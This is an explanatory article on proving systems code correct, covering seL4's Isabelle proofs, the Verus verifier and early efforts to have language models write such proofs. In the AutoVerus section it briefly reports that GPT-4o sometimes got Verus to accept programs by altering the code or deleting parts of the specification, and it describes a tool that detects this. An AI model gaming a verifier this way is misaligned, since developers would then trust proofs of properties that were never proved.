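# Automating proofs for verified systems code: seL4, Verus and what followed

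## How systems code is proved correct in seL4 and Verus

Formal verification means proving, in mathematical logic, that a program does what a precise description requires. Unlike a test, which runs the program on chosen inputs, a proof covers every input and every state the program can reach. This makes verification attractive for systems software, meaning the operating systems, storage systems and distributed systems on which other programs run, because one fault there can make all of those programs fail. But the proofs have taken a lot of work. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has fewer than 9,000 lines of C, and its first correctness proof took about 20 person-years.

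Since 2024 researchers have tried to have language models write such proofs, and in 2026 AI agents proved a small Unix-like kernel correct. Many of these attempts use either seL4, whose proofs people wrote in a language called Isabelle/HOL, or Rust programs that developers verify with a tool called Verus. Writing a proof for seL4 takes quite different work from writing one in Verus, whether a human or a machine does it.

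### The basic terms

A *specification* states in logic what a program must do. For a sorting routine, it might require that the output be in ascending order and hold the same items as the input. Verifying that a program meets its specification requires proving all of its *proof obligations*, which are individual logical statements. One obligation for the sorting routine is that it never reads past the end of its array. A *lemma* is a proved statement used as a step in larger proofs. An *invariant* is a property that holds at every pass through a loop or in every reachable state of a system, such as the rule that each element of a doubly linked list has a successor that points back to it.

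A *proof assistant* is a program that checks every step of the proofs people write in it. In Isabelle/HOL, for example, one can prove by induction that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. An *SMT solver* tries to prove or disprove logical formulas without a human-written proof. For example, the solver Z3 can confirm that y is greater than 4 if x is greater than 3 and y equals x + 1.

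*Refinement* means that a more abstract program allows every behaviour of a concrete one. For example, a scheduler that always runs the highest-priority ready thread refines a description that lets it run any ready thread. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to guarantee what it appears to guarantee. If a proof is about C source code, the trusted computing base includes the compiler, since a faulty compiler could turn correct source into a wrong executable.

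### From abstract specification to C

seL4 is a microkernel. It keeps only a few mechanisms in the processor's privileged mode (threads, address spaces, message passing, access control) and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. A team in Sydney, at the research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales, designed the kernel and its proof together. They finished on July 29, 2009, when, according to the history on seL4's website, they eliminated the last "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a theorem that still lacks a proof.

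The proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) illustrates them with the scheduler. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, describes what each system call does but not how. Its scheduler picks any runnable thread, or else the idle thread. The executable specification, 13,000 lines generated by a translator from a Haskell prototype, specifies how the scheduler chooses. It searches the priority queues from highest to lowest priority and takes turns among the threads within each queue. The C code, 8,700 lines plus 600 of assembly, implements those queues with arrays and pointers. Each layer adds something to prove. For example, the queues duplicate information already held in the thread states, so the proof has to establish that the two copies always agree.

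The team proved refinement between two layers by forward simulation. This means choosing a relation R between concrete states s and abstract states σ, then showing that whenever R(σ, s) holds and the concrete system can step from s to s′, the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′). If this holds for each step, it holds for runs of any length. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

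This means that, if the assumptions hold, the C code cannot crash, dereference a null pointer or loop forever inside a system call. It also makes many further properties of the kernel easier to prove. For a large class of properties, it is enough to prove them for the abstract specification, which is about a third of the size of the C code. They then hold for the C code without a separate proof.

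The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 percent of the effort in the step from abstract to executable specification. Some are simple, such as the rule that the idle thread is always in the idle state. Others relate distant parts of memory. For example, if a capability (an access token) to reply to a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Invariants take a lot of work because each must be proved for the whole kernel. An invariant about the scheduler's queue needs a proof for every kernel operation, including those that don't edit the queue, since any of them might damage it through a stray pointer.

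The seL4 team added single-use reply capabilities late in the project. The change touched less than 5 percent of the code, but it broke so many assumptions about how capabilities are created and deleted that re-verification took about a person-year, 17 percent of the original proof effort.

Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had found before it began in earnest. The 144 were typos, misreadings of the specification and missing checks, often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the earlier proof step had already removed such flaws from the design.

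### Down to the binary, and up to security

The 2009 theorem covered only the source code and assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache handling and hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports how later proofs removed the assumption about the compiler. The project could have used CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. Colias Group (2025) gives two reasons why it did not: CompCert produces slower code than the standard compiler, GCC, and its proof uses another logic and another formal reading of C, so the two proofs would not fit together. The project instead uses GCC and checks its output without trusting the compiler. A chain of tools translates both the binary and the C code into a common form and proves, function by function, that the binary does what the C proof assumes.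 SMT solvers do part of this work, so the result is not, strictly speaking, a single theorem inside Isabelle.

A kernel can implement its specification perfectly and still let one program read another's secrets, if the specification allows it. The security proofs address this by establishing three properties of the specification. Integrity means that no program can change data without authority to write it. Availability means that no program can take away another's resources without authority. Confidentiality means that an isolated program cannot learn what other programs are doing.

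Integrity passes down to the C code through refinement with no extra work, but confidentiality does not. Where a specification leaves a choice open, an implementation can base that choice on a secret and still refine the specification. The team therefore had to rewrite the abstract specification to remove such choices, then repair the existing refinement proofs to match.

According to Heiser (2026) in *seL4*, the proofs still rest on assumptions about the hardware, the boot code and a small amount of assembly. They apply only to a single processor core and do not rule out timing leaks. Heiser also describes the variant for mixed-criticality real-time systems as unverified, with verification expected to be complete in 2027, though an announcement on seL4's website reports a finished correctness proof of that variant for one processor architecture, RISC-V.

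The proofs page on seL4's website reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009. This is the project's own count, but over the same years the developers did find defects in unverified configurations of the kernel, and small ones in every kind of unverified code that the verified configurations depend on.

### One lemma, step by step

The refinement theorem is proved from thousands of small lemmas, and most attempts to automate seL4 proofs target these lemmas. A typical one is a *Hoare triple*, written {P} f {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before function f runs, then condition Q holds after it. For example, a simplified lemma in the style of seL4 states that the function `pause`, which takes thread t out of the scheduler's queue and marks it inactive, preserves the idle-thread invariant.

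```
pause t  =  do dequeue t; set_state t Inactive od

lemma pause_idle [wp]:
  {λs. state s idle = Idle ∧ t ≠ idle}
     pause t
  {λ_ s. state s idle = Idle}
  apply (unfold pause_def)
  apply wp
  apply simp
  done
```

Here `s` is the whole state of the kernel, and `state s idle` is the state of the idle thread. Each line that begins with `apply` runs a *tactic*, a command that transforms what remains to be proved. The first replaces `pause` with its definition. Another, `wp`, short for weakest precondition, works backwards from Q.

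1. The last command in `pause` is `set_state t Inactive`. The rule for this command is that Q holds afterwards if Q, with t's state replaced by Inactive, holds beforehand. So `wp` turns the postcondition into "(if idle = t then Inactive else state s idle) = Idle".
2. The command before it is `dequeue t`. An earlier lemma established that `dequeue` changes only the queue, so anything true of the thread states before it is still true after it. The condition passes through unchanged.
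3. No commands are left. The remaining obligation is that P implies the condition just computed. Since P includes t ≠ idle, the "if" takes its second branch, and the simplifier `simp` finishes the proof.

Without the condition "t ≠ idle", `wp` runs as before, but the last obligation is false when t is the idle thread, so no tactic can prove it. The proof engineer has to notice the missing condition and add it, and every function that calls `pause` must then establish it too. If the lemma about `dequeue` hasn't been proved yet, `wp` stops halfway, and the engineer must state and prove that lemma first. The tag `[wp]` after the lemma's name adds it to the rules that `wp` uses, so each finished lemma makes later ones easier to prove.

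Real lemmas look much the same but depend on more of the project. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses one called `lec_ex_cap_to`, about a function that looks up a list of capabilities. The lemma states that every capability the function returns has a matching entry in a capability table. Proving it requires the function's definition and an existing lemma about walking through lists. The definitions, lemmas and earlier proofs that a given proof may need are called the *proof context*. In seL4, someone has to find the two or three relevant items among hundreds of thousands of lines.

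### What the proof cost

Published sizes for the original seL4 proof range from about 100,000 to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, mostly because the counts cover different things. Klein and colleagues' 2009 paper gives 110,000 lines for the refinement from abstract to executable specification and 55,000 for the refinement from there to C, a total of 165,000. Adding the general framework, the libraries and some machine-generated proofs brings the total to 200,000. Figures of just over 100,000 in later papers are consistent with counting only the first refinement. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives "more than 150,000", presumably counted before the proof was finished, since the paper's conference opened only a month after its completion. The proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C and left out the boot code, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems,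 the research group behind seL4.

All these numbers are for 2009. The collection of proofs and specifications has since grown to cover new properties, features and processor architectures. Klein and colleagues counted 480,000 lines in their 2014 article. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives a figure of over 600,000 by 2017, and Andronick's *The seL4 Verification Journey* (2022) reports more than a million.

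The reported effort for the first proof varies for the same reason. Sources give 11, 20 or 25 person-years, and all three figures are right. The breakdown below comes from the 2014 article.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General frameworks, libraries and proof tools | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
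| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Integrity proof | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality proof, with the changes it forced | 3.4 |
| Proof from C to binary | 2 |

The proof work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. Including the reusable tools brings the total to 20, and adding design, documentation and coding brings it to about 25. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would need only 6 person-years of proof, since the tools now exist.

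The 2014 article puts the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code. The rule of thumb for a high grade of conventional security certification, which gives weaker assurance, is $1,000 per line. (The 2009 paper gives $10,000, a typo that the later article corrects.) By the group's own analysis, this approach costs about five times as much as ordinary good engineering.

### Why larger systems are disproportionately harder

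*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018), a doctoral thesis from the same group, found that the factor of five does not stay constant as systems grow. In several large Isabelle projects, proof effort grew with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification quadrupled the effort.

The evidence that proof effort grows quadratically with specification size is indirect, because it combines two findings. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein and colleagues, describes a study of six projects, four of them parts of seL4. For each lemma, researchers compared the number of distinct definitions its statement involves with the number of lines needed to prove it. The relation was quadratic within every project, with an R² of 0.937 for seL4's abstract invariants, though its steepness differed widely between projects. A separate analysis found that effort in person-weeks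 rises linearly with lines of proof.

The quadratic fit is usually much weaker unless one leaves out definitions that a lemma mentions but its proof never uses. A wider study of about 200 Isabelle developments found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, although software verification was the best-represented kind among those that fitted best. So the law seems to describe software verification proofs rather than proofs in general, and the group does not yet treat it as a way to predict costs.

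Heiser puts a conventional kernel at about a thousand times the code size of a microkernel, and in seL4 specification size grows in proportion to code size. The quadratic law is only a rough guide, but taken literally, it raises the proof effort from 11 person-years for seL4 to 11 million for a conventional kernel. Modularity could reduce this. If a specification of size n splits into k equal and independent parts, the effort falls from n² to k(n/k)², which is n²/k. A thousand independent modules, each the size of seL4, would need about 11,000 person-years. Heiser calls this kind of calculation highly optimistic, because the interfaces between modules need specifications too, and because a minimal kernel such as seL4 has little internal modularity to exploit. Even the lower estimate is too high for mainstream systems to be verified by hand.

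### Verus: proofs inside the program

In Verus, the developer writes the program, its specification and any hints for the proof in one Rust file, and an SMT solver completes the proof where it can. Researchers at VMware Research, Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich, Microsoft Research and elsewhere built it. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues described the language and its theory in *Verus* (2023) and the version for large systems in *Verus* (2024).

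A function's specification has two clauses. `requires` states what must hold when the function starts, and `ensures` states what will hold when it returns. They correspond to P and Q in a Hoare triple. In an example from the 2024 paper, the function `pop` on a linked list requires that the list is not empty, and ensures that the result is the old first element and that the list afterwards is the old list without that element.

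Code in Verus comes in three modes. Specification code consists of pure mathematical functions, which must terminate and may use unbounded integers. Proof code consists of lemmas and the steps that prove them. Executable code is ordinary Rust. Specification and proof code are *ghost code*, which Verus checks and deletes before compilation, so it adds no run-time overhead. Recursive specification and proof functions need a `decreases` clause, which names a quantity that shrinks with each call. Without this rule, a lemma could be used to prove any statement, even a false one, by calling itself.

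Verus uses Rust's ownership rules to simplify proofs. Each value in Rust has exactly one owner. Other code may borrow the value, but either many borrowers may read it or a single borrower may change it. The Rust compiler enforces these rules quickly and without proof. If two variables p and q both lead to data in memory, a change to q's data could invalidate a known fact about p's data. In C, somebody has to rule this out by proving that the two regions do not overlap, and many of seL4's invariants serve such purposes. In Rust, the compiler has already ruled out the overlap, so Verus can treat owned data as mathematical values and rarely has to mention memory in its formulas.

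Ownership also applies to proof code. A ghost variable can represent permission to write to a memory location. Because Rust forbids copying the variable, no two parts of the program can hold that permission at the same time. This lets Verus verify pointer-based structures, such as doubly linked lists, that ordinary Rust handles only in code marked as unsafe.

Verus verifies one function at a time. It assumes the function's `requires` clause and works backwards from the `ensures` clause to compute the condition under which the function is correct. seL4's `wp` works on the same idea, but in Verus no human looks at the intermediate results. Where the function calls another, Verus has to prove the callee's `requires` clause and can then assume its `ensures` clause. Verus also adds conditions the developer didn't write, such as that the result of every addition fits in its integer type. It sends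 the resulting formula to Z3, along with the definitions the formula depends on. The function is verified if Z3 proves that no values make the formula false.

Z3 can fail to prove a true formula, and the developer must then help it. One reason is that some proofs need induction. The 2023 paper verifies a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers, and proving that it cannot overflow requires the fact that the sequence never decreases. Z3 will not find the inductive argument for this, so the developer writes it as a recursive proof function and calls it at the right place. Statements of the form "for all x" also cause trouble, because Z3 must choose which values of x to try. It chooses them by matching patterns. For example, it tries a statement about f(x) for x = 3 once the term f(3) appears somewhere in the proof. Broad patterns produce so many instances that the solver times out. Verus prefers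 narrow patterns, but Z3 may then not try the instance it needs until the developer writes an assertion that mentions it.

### A worked example: counting non-zero entries

The following function counts the non-zero entries of an array. Its specification is deliberately modest, namely that the count never exceeds the array's length.

```
fn count_nonzero(a: &Vec<u64>) -> (count: usize)
    ensures count <= a.len(),
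{
    let mut count: usize = 0;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < a.len()
        invariant
            i <= a.len(),
            count <= i,
        decreases a.len() - i,
    {
        if a[i] != 0 { count = count + 1; }
        i = i + 1;
    }
    count
}
```

Without the two lines under `invariant`, Verus reports two errors, although the program is correct. Verus checks the loop body once, for an arbitrary iteration, and assumes only the loop condition and the invariant about the variables that the loop changes. With no invariant, `count` could already be the largest number that fits its type, so `count + 1` might overflow. `count` could also have any value after the loop, so Verus can't prove the `ensures` clause.

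The line `count <= i` repairs both. Write n for the length of the array, which itself fits in the type `usize`. The obligations are now:

- On entry, 0 ≤ 0.
- No overflow: if count ≤ i and i < n, then count + 1 ≤ n, which fits.
- Preservation: if count ≤ i, then count + 1 ≤ i + 1, and the case where `count` stays the same is easier still.
- On exit: count ≤ i and i ≤ n give count ≤ n, the postcondition.

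The companion line `i <= a.len()` is needed only for the last of these, because the end of the loop by itself shows that `i` is at least `n`, not that it equals `n`. Z3 proves all four at once. The programmer only had to think of `count <= i` and did not write a proof in the usual sense.

This specification is weak because a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. A stronger one would define a recursive specification function `nonzero` on sequences and require `count` to equal `nonzero` of the whole array. The loop invariant would also have to include the fact that `count` equals `nonzero` of the first i entries. Verus would then need an assertion that the first i + 1 entries are the first i entries with one more at the end, so that Z3 can unfold the recursive definition. Anyone who drops `count <= i` from the invariant must replace it with an inductive lemma that `nonzero` of a sequence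 never exceeds its length. Verifiers don't check whether a specification captures what people want, and a later section discusses this problem.

### Two kinds of work

In Isabelle, the user writes a proof as a script of commands and sees the remaining goals after each one. The skill lies in choosing the next tactic and knowing which of many thousands of lemmas applies. In Verus, the user writes annotations (invariants, assertions and occasionally lemmas), and Verus then checks the whole function. If the check fails, Verus reports the clause it could not prove but shows no intermediate goals, and it may be unclear whether the program is wrong, the invariant is too weak or Z3 needs a hint.

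Verus-style proofs are far shorter relative to the code than seL4's. The systems in the 2024 paper, which include a page table and a memory allocator, comprise 6,100 lines of code and 31,000 lines of proof, or about five lines of proof per line of code. For seL4, the two refinement proofs come to roughly 22 lines per verified line of C. This comparison somewhat overstates Verus's advantage, since the programs and the properties differ and Rust's compiler does work that the seL4 team had to do by hand. Verus also requires trust in more software. Isabelle can export its proofs for a small independent checker, whereas Verus users have to trust the verifier itself, Z3 and the Rust compiler.

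The remaining work can still be substantial. One case study was a table that records which machine stores which keys. A single operation on it took several days and about 300 lines of proof, mostly case distinctions and assertions to guide how Z3 handled "for all" statements. The developers then restated the problem to treat keys only as ordered elements, not as numbers. This put the problem within a restricted logic that Z3 can decide automatically, so they had to write almost nothing besides an invariant.

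## First tests of language models on seL4 lemmas, 2024

In 2024 two groups tested whether language models could write Isabelle proofs for seL4. Both gave models the statements, but not the proofs, of lemmas that the seL4 team had already proved, then used Isabelle to check the models' proofs. The best model proved 27 percent of the lemmas in one test and 8 percent in the other. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which lemmas each group chose and how much help the models had.

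### Why a project lemma is harder than an exercise

The proof context of an seL4 lemma consists largely of definitions and lemmas found only in seL4. A textbook exercise, such as the list-reversal proof mentioned earlier, depends on one or two definitions that the student has just read. The usual benchmark for AI provers at the time, miniF2F, also relies on familiar material, since it consists of competition mathematics and the background to such problems appears many times in models' training data.

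The lemmas a proof needs to cite can be many imports away. Isabelle groups proof files into *sessions*, much like packages in a programming language. The session for the invariants of seL4's abstract specification builds on four other sessions, and its files also import one another. In *FVEL*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2024) extracted 29,125 lemmas from the project and measured how deep each one lies in this graph of imports. More than half were at depth 78 or greater, and the deepest file was at 156. Most of the proofs are short, though. About 41 percent take a single step, and 86 percent take at most ten. For a large share of the lemmas, the hard part is therefore knowing which other lemmas to cite.

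Imitating a similar proof is of limited help. Ahn, Yeo and colleagues (2026) note in *PROMISE* that the same short sequences of tactics recur throughout large verification projects, but that goals that look alike can need different steps because their assumptions or available lemmas differ. Outside seL4, *VeriSoftBench* (2026) tested provers on 500 proof obligations from projects in Lean, another proof assistant, and found that success fell most strongly as dependencies became deeper. Giving the provers a curated selection of relevant material helped, but many obligations remained unproved.

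### How Selene works

In *Selene*, Zhang, Lu and Duan (2024) built a benchmark from seL4's refinement proofs. They found the lemmas with a simple parser and left out any whose human proof was longer than 20 lines. They also left out lemmas inside Isabelle's parameterised contexts, which their checking method could not handle. This left 5,464 lemmas from 11 sessions. All but 45 had *procedural* proofs, which list tactics without stating the intermediate results, like the proof of `pause_idle` above. The other 45 had *declarative* proofs, which state those results. They graded the procedural lemmas by the length of the human proof: one line, two to six lines, or seven to twenty.

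Checking a proof in its original place can mean rebuilding the whole session around it. To avoid this, the team split each session in two. The first part holds everything the target lemma may depend on, including the earlier contents of its own file, and Isabelle builds it once and saves the result. The second part holds only the target lemma, so Isabelle can load the saved result and check just the new proof. The average check time fell from 146–217 seconds, depending on the grade, to 36–51 seconds.

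The prompt contained an instruction that mentioned seL4, five example lemmas of the same grade with their human proofs, and the statement to be proved. It did not include the relevant definitions or a list of available lemmas, and the models had to generate the whole proof without feedback on how each step changed the goal. The team measured success with one attempt and with five, counting a lemma as proved if at least one attempt was accepted. An attempt failed if it left the proof unfinished with "sorry" or the similar command "oops", or if checking took more than ten minutes.

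The table gives success rates in percent, with the number of lemmas in each grade. The last column combines the four grades.

| Model and help | 1 line (139) | 2–6 lines (104) | 7–20 lines (59) | Declarative (38) | All (340) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, one attempt | 28.1 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, five attempts | 35.3 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 41.7 | 7.7 | 0 | 10.5 | 20.6 |
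| GPT-4, five attempts | 51.8 | 12.5 | 1.7 | 15.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4, similar lemma shown | 47.5 | 14.4 | 1.7 | 10.5 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4, dependencies shown | 52.5 | 14.4 | 1.7 | not tested | – |
| GPT-4, second try with error message | 53.2 | 9.6 | 0 | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4, second try without it | 49.6 | 7.7 | 0 | 10.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4, similar lemma and error message | 61.9 | 20.2 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 32.6 |

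The success rate drops steeply after the one-line proofs. The 1.7 percent for the grade with the longest proofs is one lemma out of 59. GPT-4 did better on declarative lemmas, although most of their proofs are about as long. This may be because writing down intermediate goals makes the reasoning easier.

About 40 percent of GPT-4's failed first attempts cited something that does not exist in seL4, and most of the others used tactics that did not finish the proof. One lemma about interrupt states needs only `by simp`. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote that, but GPT-4 added the name of a definition, `internal_state_if_def`, which Isabelle rejected as undefined.

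### What the extra help did

The team tried three kinds of help. In the *similar lemma* condition, a keyword search found the passage of seL4's proofs most like the target statement, and the team showed the model its first ten lines. The search excluded the target's own proof. In the *dependency* condition, the team showed the model the first five lines of the source of each fact cited in the human proof. This gives away part of the answer, so Zhang, Lu and Duan treat the result as an upper limit. In the third condition, when a model's first proof failed, the team gave it Isabelle's error message and had it generate another proof.

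Giving GPT-4 the dependencies cut its undefined-name errors on one-line lemmas from 38 to 16, but failures from bad reasoning rose slightly, from 41 to 45. Some proofs that had failed because GPT-4 lacked the right name now failed for another reason. So even with a perfect search for relevant lemmas, GPT-4 would have fallen well short of proving most of seL4.

The team concluded that error messages matter, because a second try helped less without one. Across all 340 lemmas, a second try gained 21 proofs with the error message and 11 without it, so about half of the benefit came from trying again.

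### Which lemmas the 27 percent covers

For *Selene*, Zhang, Lu and Duan sampled 405 lemmas and found that 360 still passed with their human proofs after being isolated. They used 20 of these as worked examples in the prompts and tested on the other 340. *Selene* therefore describes a benchmark of 360 lemmas, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, an unrelated group writing in 2026, cite *Selene*'s best average as 27.06 percent on 340.

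In Selene, GPT-4 proved 92 of 340 lemmas (27.06 percent) with five attempts per lemma and no extra help. With one attempt it proved 70, which is why other papers give Selene's result as 20 percent. It did better when given a similar lemma and an error message, proving 111 (32.6 percent) in at most two tries.

The sample also has too many declarative lemmas and too few of two to six lines compared with the collection it came from. This makes little difference, since reweighting GPT-4's five-attempt results to match all 5,464 lemmas gives about 25 percent. Leaving out proofs of more than 20 lines probably matters more for estimating how much of an engineer's work a model could do, since those proofs take the most writing.

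### FVEL and its dataset

Lin and colleagues built the FVEL environment to verify C programs from start to finish. It translates C code into Isabelle definitions. A language model then writes a lemma stating that the code is correct and tries to prove it, with Isabelle returning error messages. Llama 3 8B solved 69 of 1,000 problems from a software verification competition before training on seL4 proofs and 81 after. The 17 percent improvement reported in the paper is relative, as the success rate rose from 6.9 to 8.1 percent. The best conventional verifier in the comparison, which uses no language model, solved 374.

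Some of the solved problems may not be verified programs, because the model also wrote the specifications, which could be wrong. Lin and colleagues leave open how to check them.

The dataset, FVELER, has had more influence than the environment. It records 200,646 proof steps from the seL4 version of March 2024, along with Isabelle's proof state at each step. Lin and colleagues divided the 29,125 lemmas into four sets:

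- 26,081 for training
- 1,115 for validation
- 1,077 for testing
- 852 for a "test-hard" set, taken from three sessions that appear in none of the other sets

Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each trained on the training set for about 30 hours, using one consumer graphics card. At test time, each model saw only the lemma's statement and had one attempt. Training raised the number of test-set lemmas that Llama 3 proved from 39 (3.6 percent) to 88 (8.2 percent), and the number that Mistral proved from 26 to 74. On test-hard, the trained models proved 64 lemmas (7.5 percent) and 49 lemmas (5.8 percent).

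The name "test-hard" is somewhat misleading. Lin and colleagues report that its proofs are shorter than those in the ordinary test set and that its average dependency depth is 31, compared with 74, even though they say they chose its sessions for their deep dependencies. The set is useful because a model cannot have trained on neighbouring lemmas from the same session. seL4 has many nearly identical lemmas, and the ordinary test set is a random sample, so a lemma in it may closely match one in the training set.

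He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, adopted this split and reran both 2024 methods on its three evaluation sets. FVEL's method proved 7.8 percent of the lemmas. Selene's prompting method, now with the newer GPT-4o, proved 5.6 percent, whereas GPT-4 had proved 20.6 percent of Selene's own lemmas with one attempt. About two-fifths of the lemmas in each collection have one-line or one-step proofs, so proof length alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Success rates from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

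He and colleagues also ran Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that selects lemmas that may be relevant and passes them, with the goal, to conventional automatic provers. It proved 40.3 percent. Neither 2024 paper had reported this baseline, which would have made their results look much less impressive.

### What people concluded in 2024

Zhang, Lu and Duan thought their results were promising and the remaining problems could be solved. They proposed finding relevant lemmas automatically and letting the model see the proof state after each step, as a human engineer does. Lin and colleagues attributed the low success rates to a lack of training data and to seL4's procedural style, in which even people cannot follow a proof without running it. From the two papers, it seemed that models might take over some routine one-line lemmas but were far from handling the proofs that occupy experts.

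That conclusion is out of date. All four models have long been superseded, and by 2026 He and colleagues had reached 77.6 percent on FVEL's evaluation sets. Their prover was built on Mistral 7B, one of the models Lin and colleagues had used, so the method was a large part of the reason the 2024 rates were low.

### Had the models already seen the proofs?

The seL4 proofs have been public since July 29, 2014, when Heiser (2014) announced their release in *seL4 is free!*, and seL4's documentation links to the current version on GitHub. Language models train on large amounts of public code, so a model's training data may include the human proof of a lemma it is later tested on. This problem, known as *contamination*, affects other proof languages too. *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* (2024), which tested models on the language F*, says the training data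 of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 very likely overlapped with its test sets, which came from GitHub.

Zhang, Lu and Duan answer that GPT-4 often used a different strategy from the human proof. In ten randomly chosen examples of one-line lemmas, only one of its proofs matched the original. Word-for-word recall is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but the same examples suggest that the models had learned about seL4 in training. For a lemma called `cte_wp_at_conj`, both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 cited another seL4 lemma, `cte_wp_at_caps_of_state`, whose name does not appear in the statement. Unless one of the five worked examples mentioned it, the name must have come from training. Such knowledge is legitimate help for someone maintaining seL4, but it would not exist for a newly written kernel.

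Lin and colleagues kept the test lemmas out of their own training set, but Mistral and Llama may already have been trained on them. They do not list contamination among their limitations. Before this additional training, the models scored 2.4 and 3.6 percent, which shows that these small models could not reproduce many of the proofs from memory. GPT-4 is far larger and may have retained more.

The 2026 papers include similar checks. Zhang, Zhang et al. also held their test lemmas out of training and found that 93.55 percent of their model's successful proofs differed from the human ones. This is weak evidence against copying, because replacing one tactic with an equivalent one makes a proof different. He et al. instead measured how similar the proofs were. Even among one- and two-line proofs, only 16.7 percent were identical to the originals, and similarity fell as proofs grew longer. They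 argue that a model reciting from memory would stay close to the original at any length. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not rule out help from remembered lemma names or fragments.

A cleaner test uses proofs written after the model's training cutoff. The evaluation of *Rango* (2024), a tool for the proof assistant Coq, included two projects created after its underlying model's cutoff. Neither Selene nor FVEL included such a test, although seL4 is well suited to one because its developers keep adding lemmas.

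## AutoVerus and the move from small programs to whole repositories, 2024 to 2025

In the same year as the first seL4 tests, a team from Microsoft Research and three universities got far higher success rates with Verus. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write proofs for 150 small Rust programs, and Verus accepted the proofs for 137 of the programs, or 91 percent. When other researchers applied the same approach to code from real systems, it solved about a fifth of the tasks.

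The choice of verifier explains some of the gap, since proving a short program in Verus mostly takes a few loop invariants and doesn't require searching through thousands of lemmas.

### Draft, refine, repair

AutoVerus takes a Rust function with `requires` and `ensures` clauses but no proof. It must return the same function with enough invariants, assertions and lemmas for Verus to accept it. It works in three phases, modelled on how a human expert builds a proof, and stops as soon as Verus reports no errors.

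In the first phase, AutoVerus gives GPT-4o some worked examples and has it write several drafts of the proof. AutoVerus runs Verus on each draft, throws out those that don't compile, and ranks the others by how many functions Verus verifies and how many errors are left. It then adds the invariants from another draft to the best draft so far and keeps the combination if it ranks higher. A merged draft can contain wrong invariants, so AutoVerus also deletes the ones Verus rejects and checks again, until all the remaining invariants hold. This pruning method, called Houdini, dates from 2001 and doesn't use a language model.

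In the second phase, AutoVerus refines the best draft using general tips about what people and models tend to forget. It uses one prompt to have the model repeat, in each loop's invariant, what the preconditions establish about inputs the loop doesn't change, and another to have it state the lengths of arrays.

The third phase repairs the proof using Verus's error messages. AutoVerus picks an error and sends the model a prompt written for that kind of error, because similar messages need different repairs. If an invariant fails before the first iteration, it may be false there, or the code before the loop may need an assertion. If it holds at first but fails after an iteration, it usually needs a second invariant to support it.

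A model can also get a program past Verus by changing the code or the specification, for instance by deleting an `ensures` clause that is difficult to prove. AutoVerus therefore uses Lynette, a tool built on Verus's own parser, to compare both with the originals, and it rejects any output that alters either. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (Zhong and Si, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o found a version that Verus accepted for 33 of 139 small programs, but for 8 of the 33 it did so only by changing the code or the specification.

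### One program through the phases

The following example is invented, but it divides the work as AutoVerus would. The function doubles every number in an array, and its precondition requires that no number exceed 1,000.

```
fn double_all(a: &Vec<u32>) -> (r: Vec<u32>)
    requires
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> a[k] <= 1000,
    ensures
        r.len() == a.len(),
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> r[k] == 2 * a[k],
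{
    let mut r: Vec<u32> = Vec::new();
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < a.len()
        invariant
            i <= a.len(),                                      // draft A
            r.len() == i,                                      // draft B
            forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> a[k] <= 1000,  // refinement
            forall|k: int| 0 <= k < i ==> r[k] == 2 * a[k],    // repair
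        decreases a.len() - i,
    {
        r.push(2 * a[i]);
        i = i + 1;
    }
    r
}
```

Suppose draft A contains only the first invariant and draft B only the second. Neither is enough to prove that `r` ends up as long as `a`, but the merged draft is. Draft A's line ensures that the loop ends with `i` equal to `a.len()`, as in the earlier counting example, and draft B's line extends that equality to the length of `r`.

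Verus still reports a possible overflow at `2 * a[i]`. The precondition rules this out, but Verus does not carry preconditions into a loop. Copying the precondition into the invariant, as the tip about unchanged inputs recommends, fixes this.

The only remaining error is an unsatisfied postcondition, which occurs because nothing in the invariant describes the contents of `r`. The repair prompt for that error instructs the model to state what the loop has achieved so far. This gives the last invariant, which is the `ensures` clause restricted to the first i entries. To prove that an iteration preserves it, Z3 needs the fact that `push` puts the new number at position i, which draft B's line provides.

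### Verus-Bench

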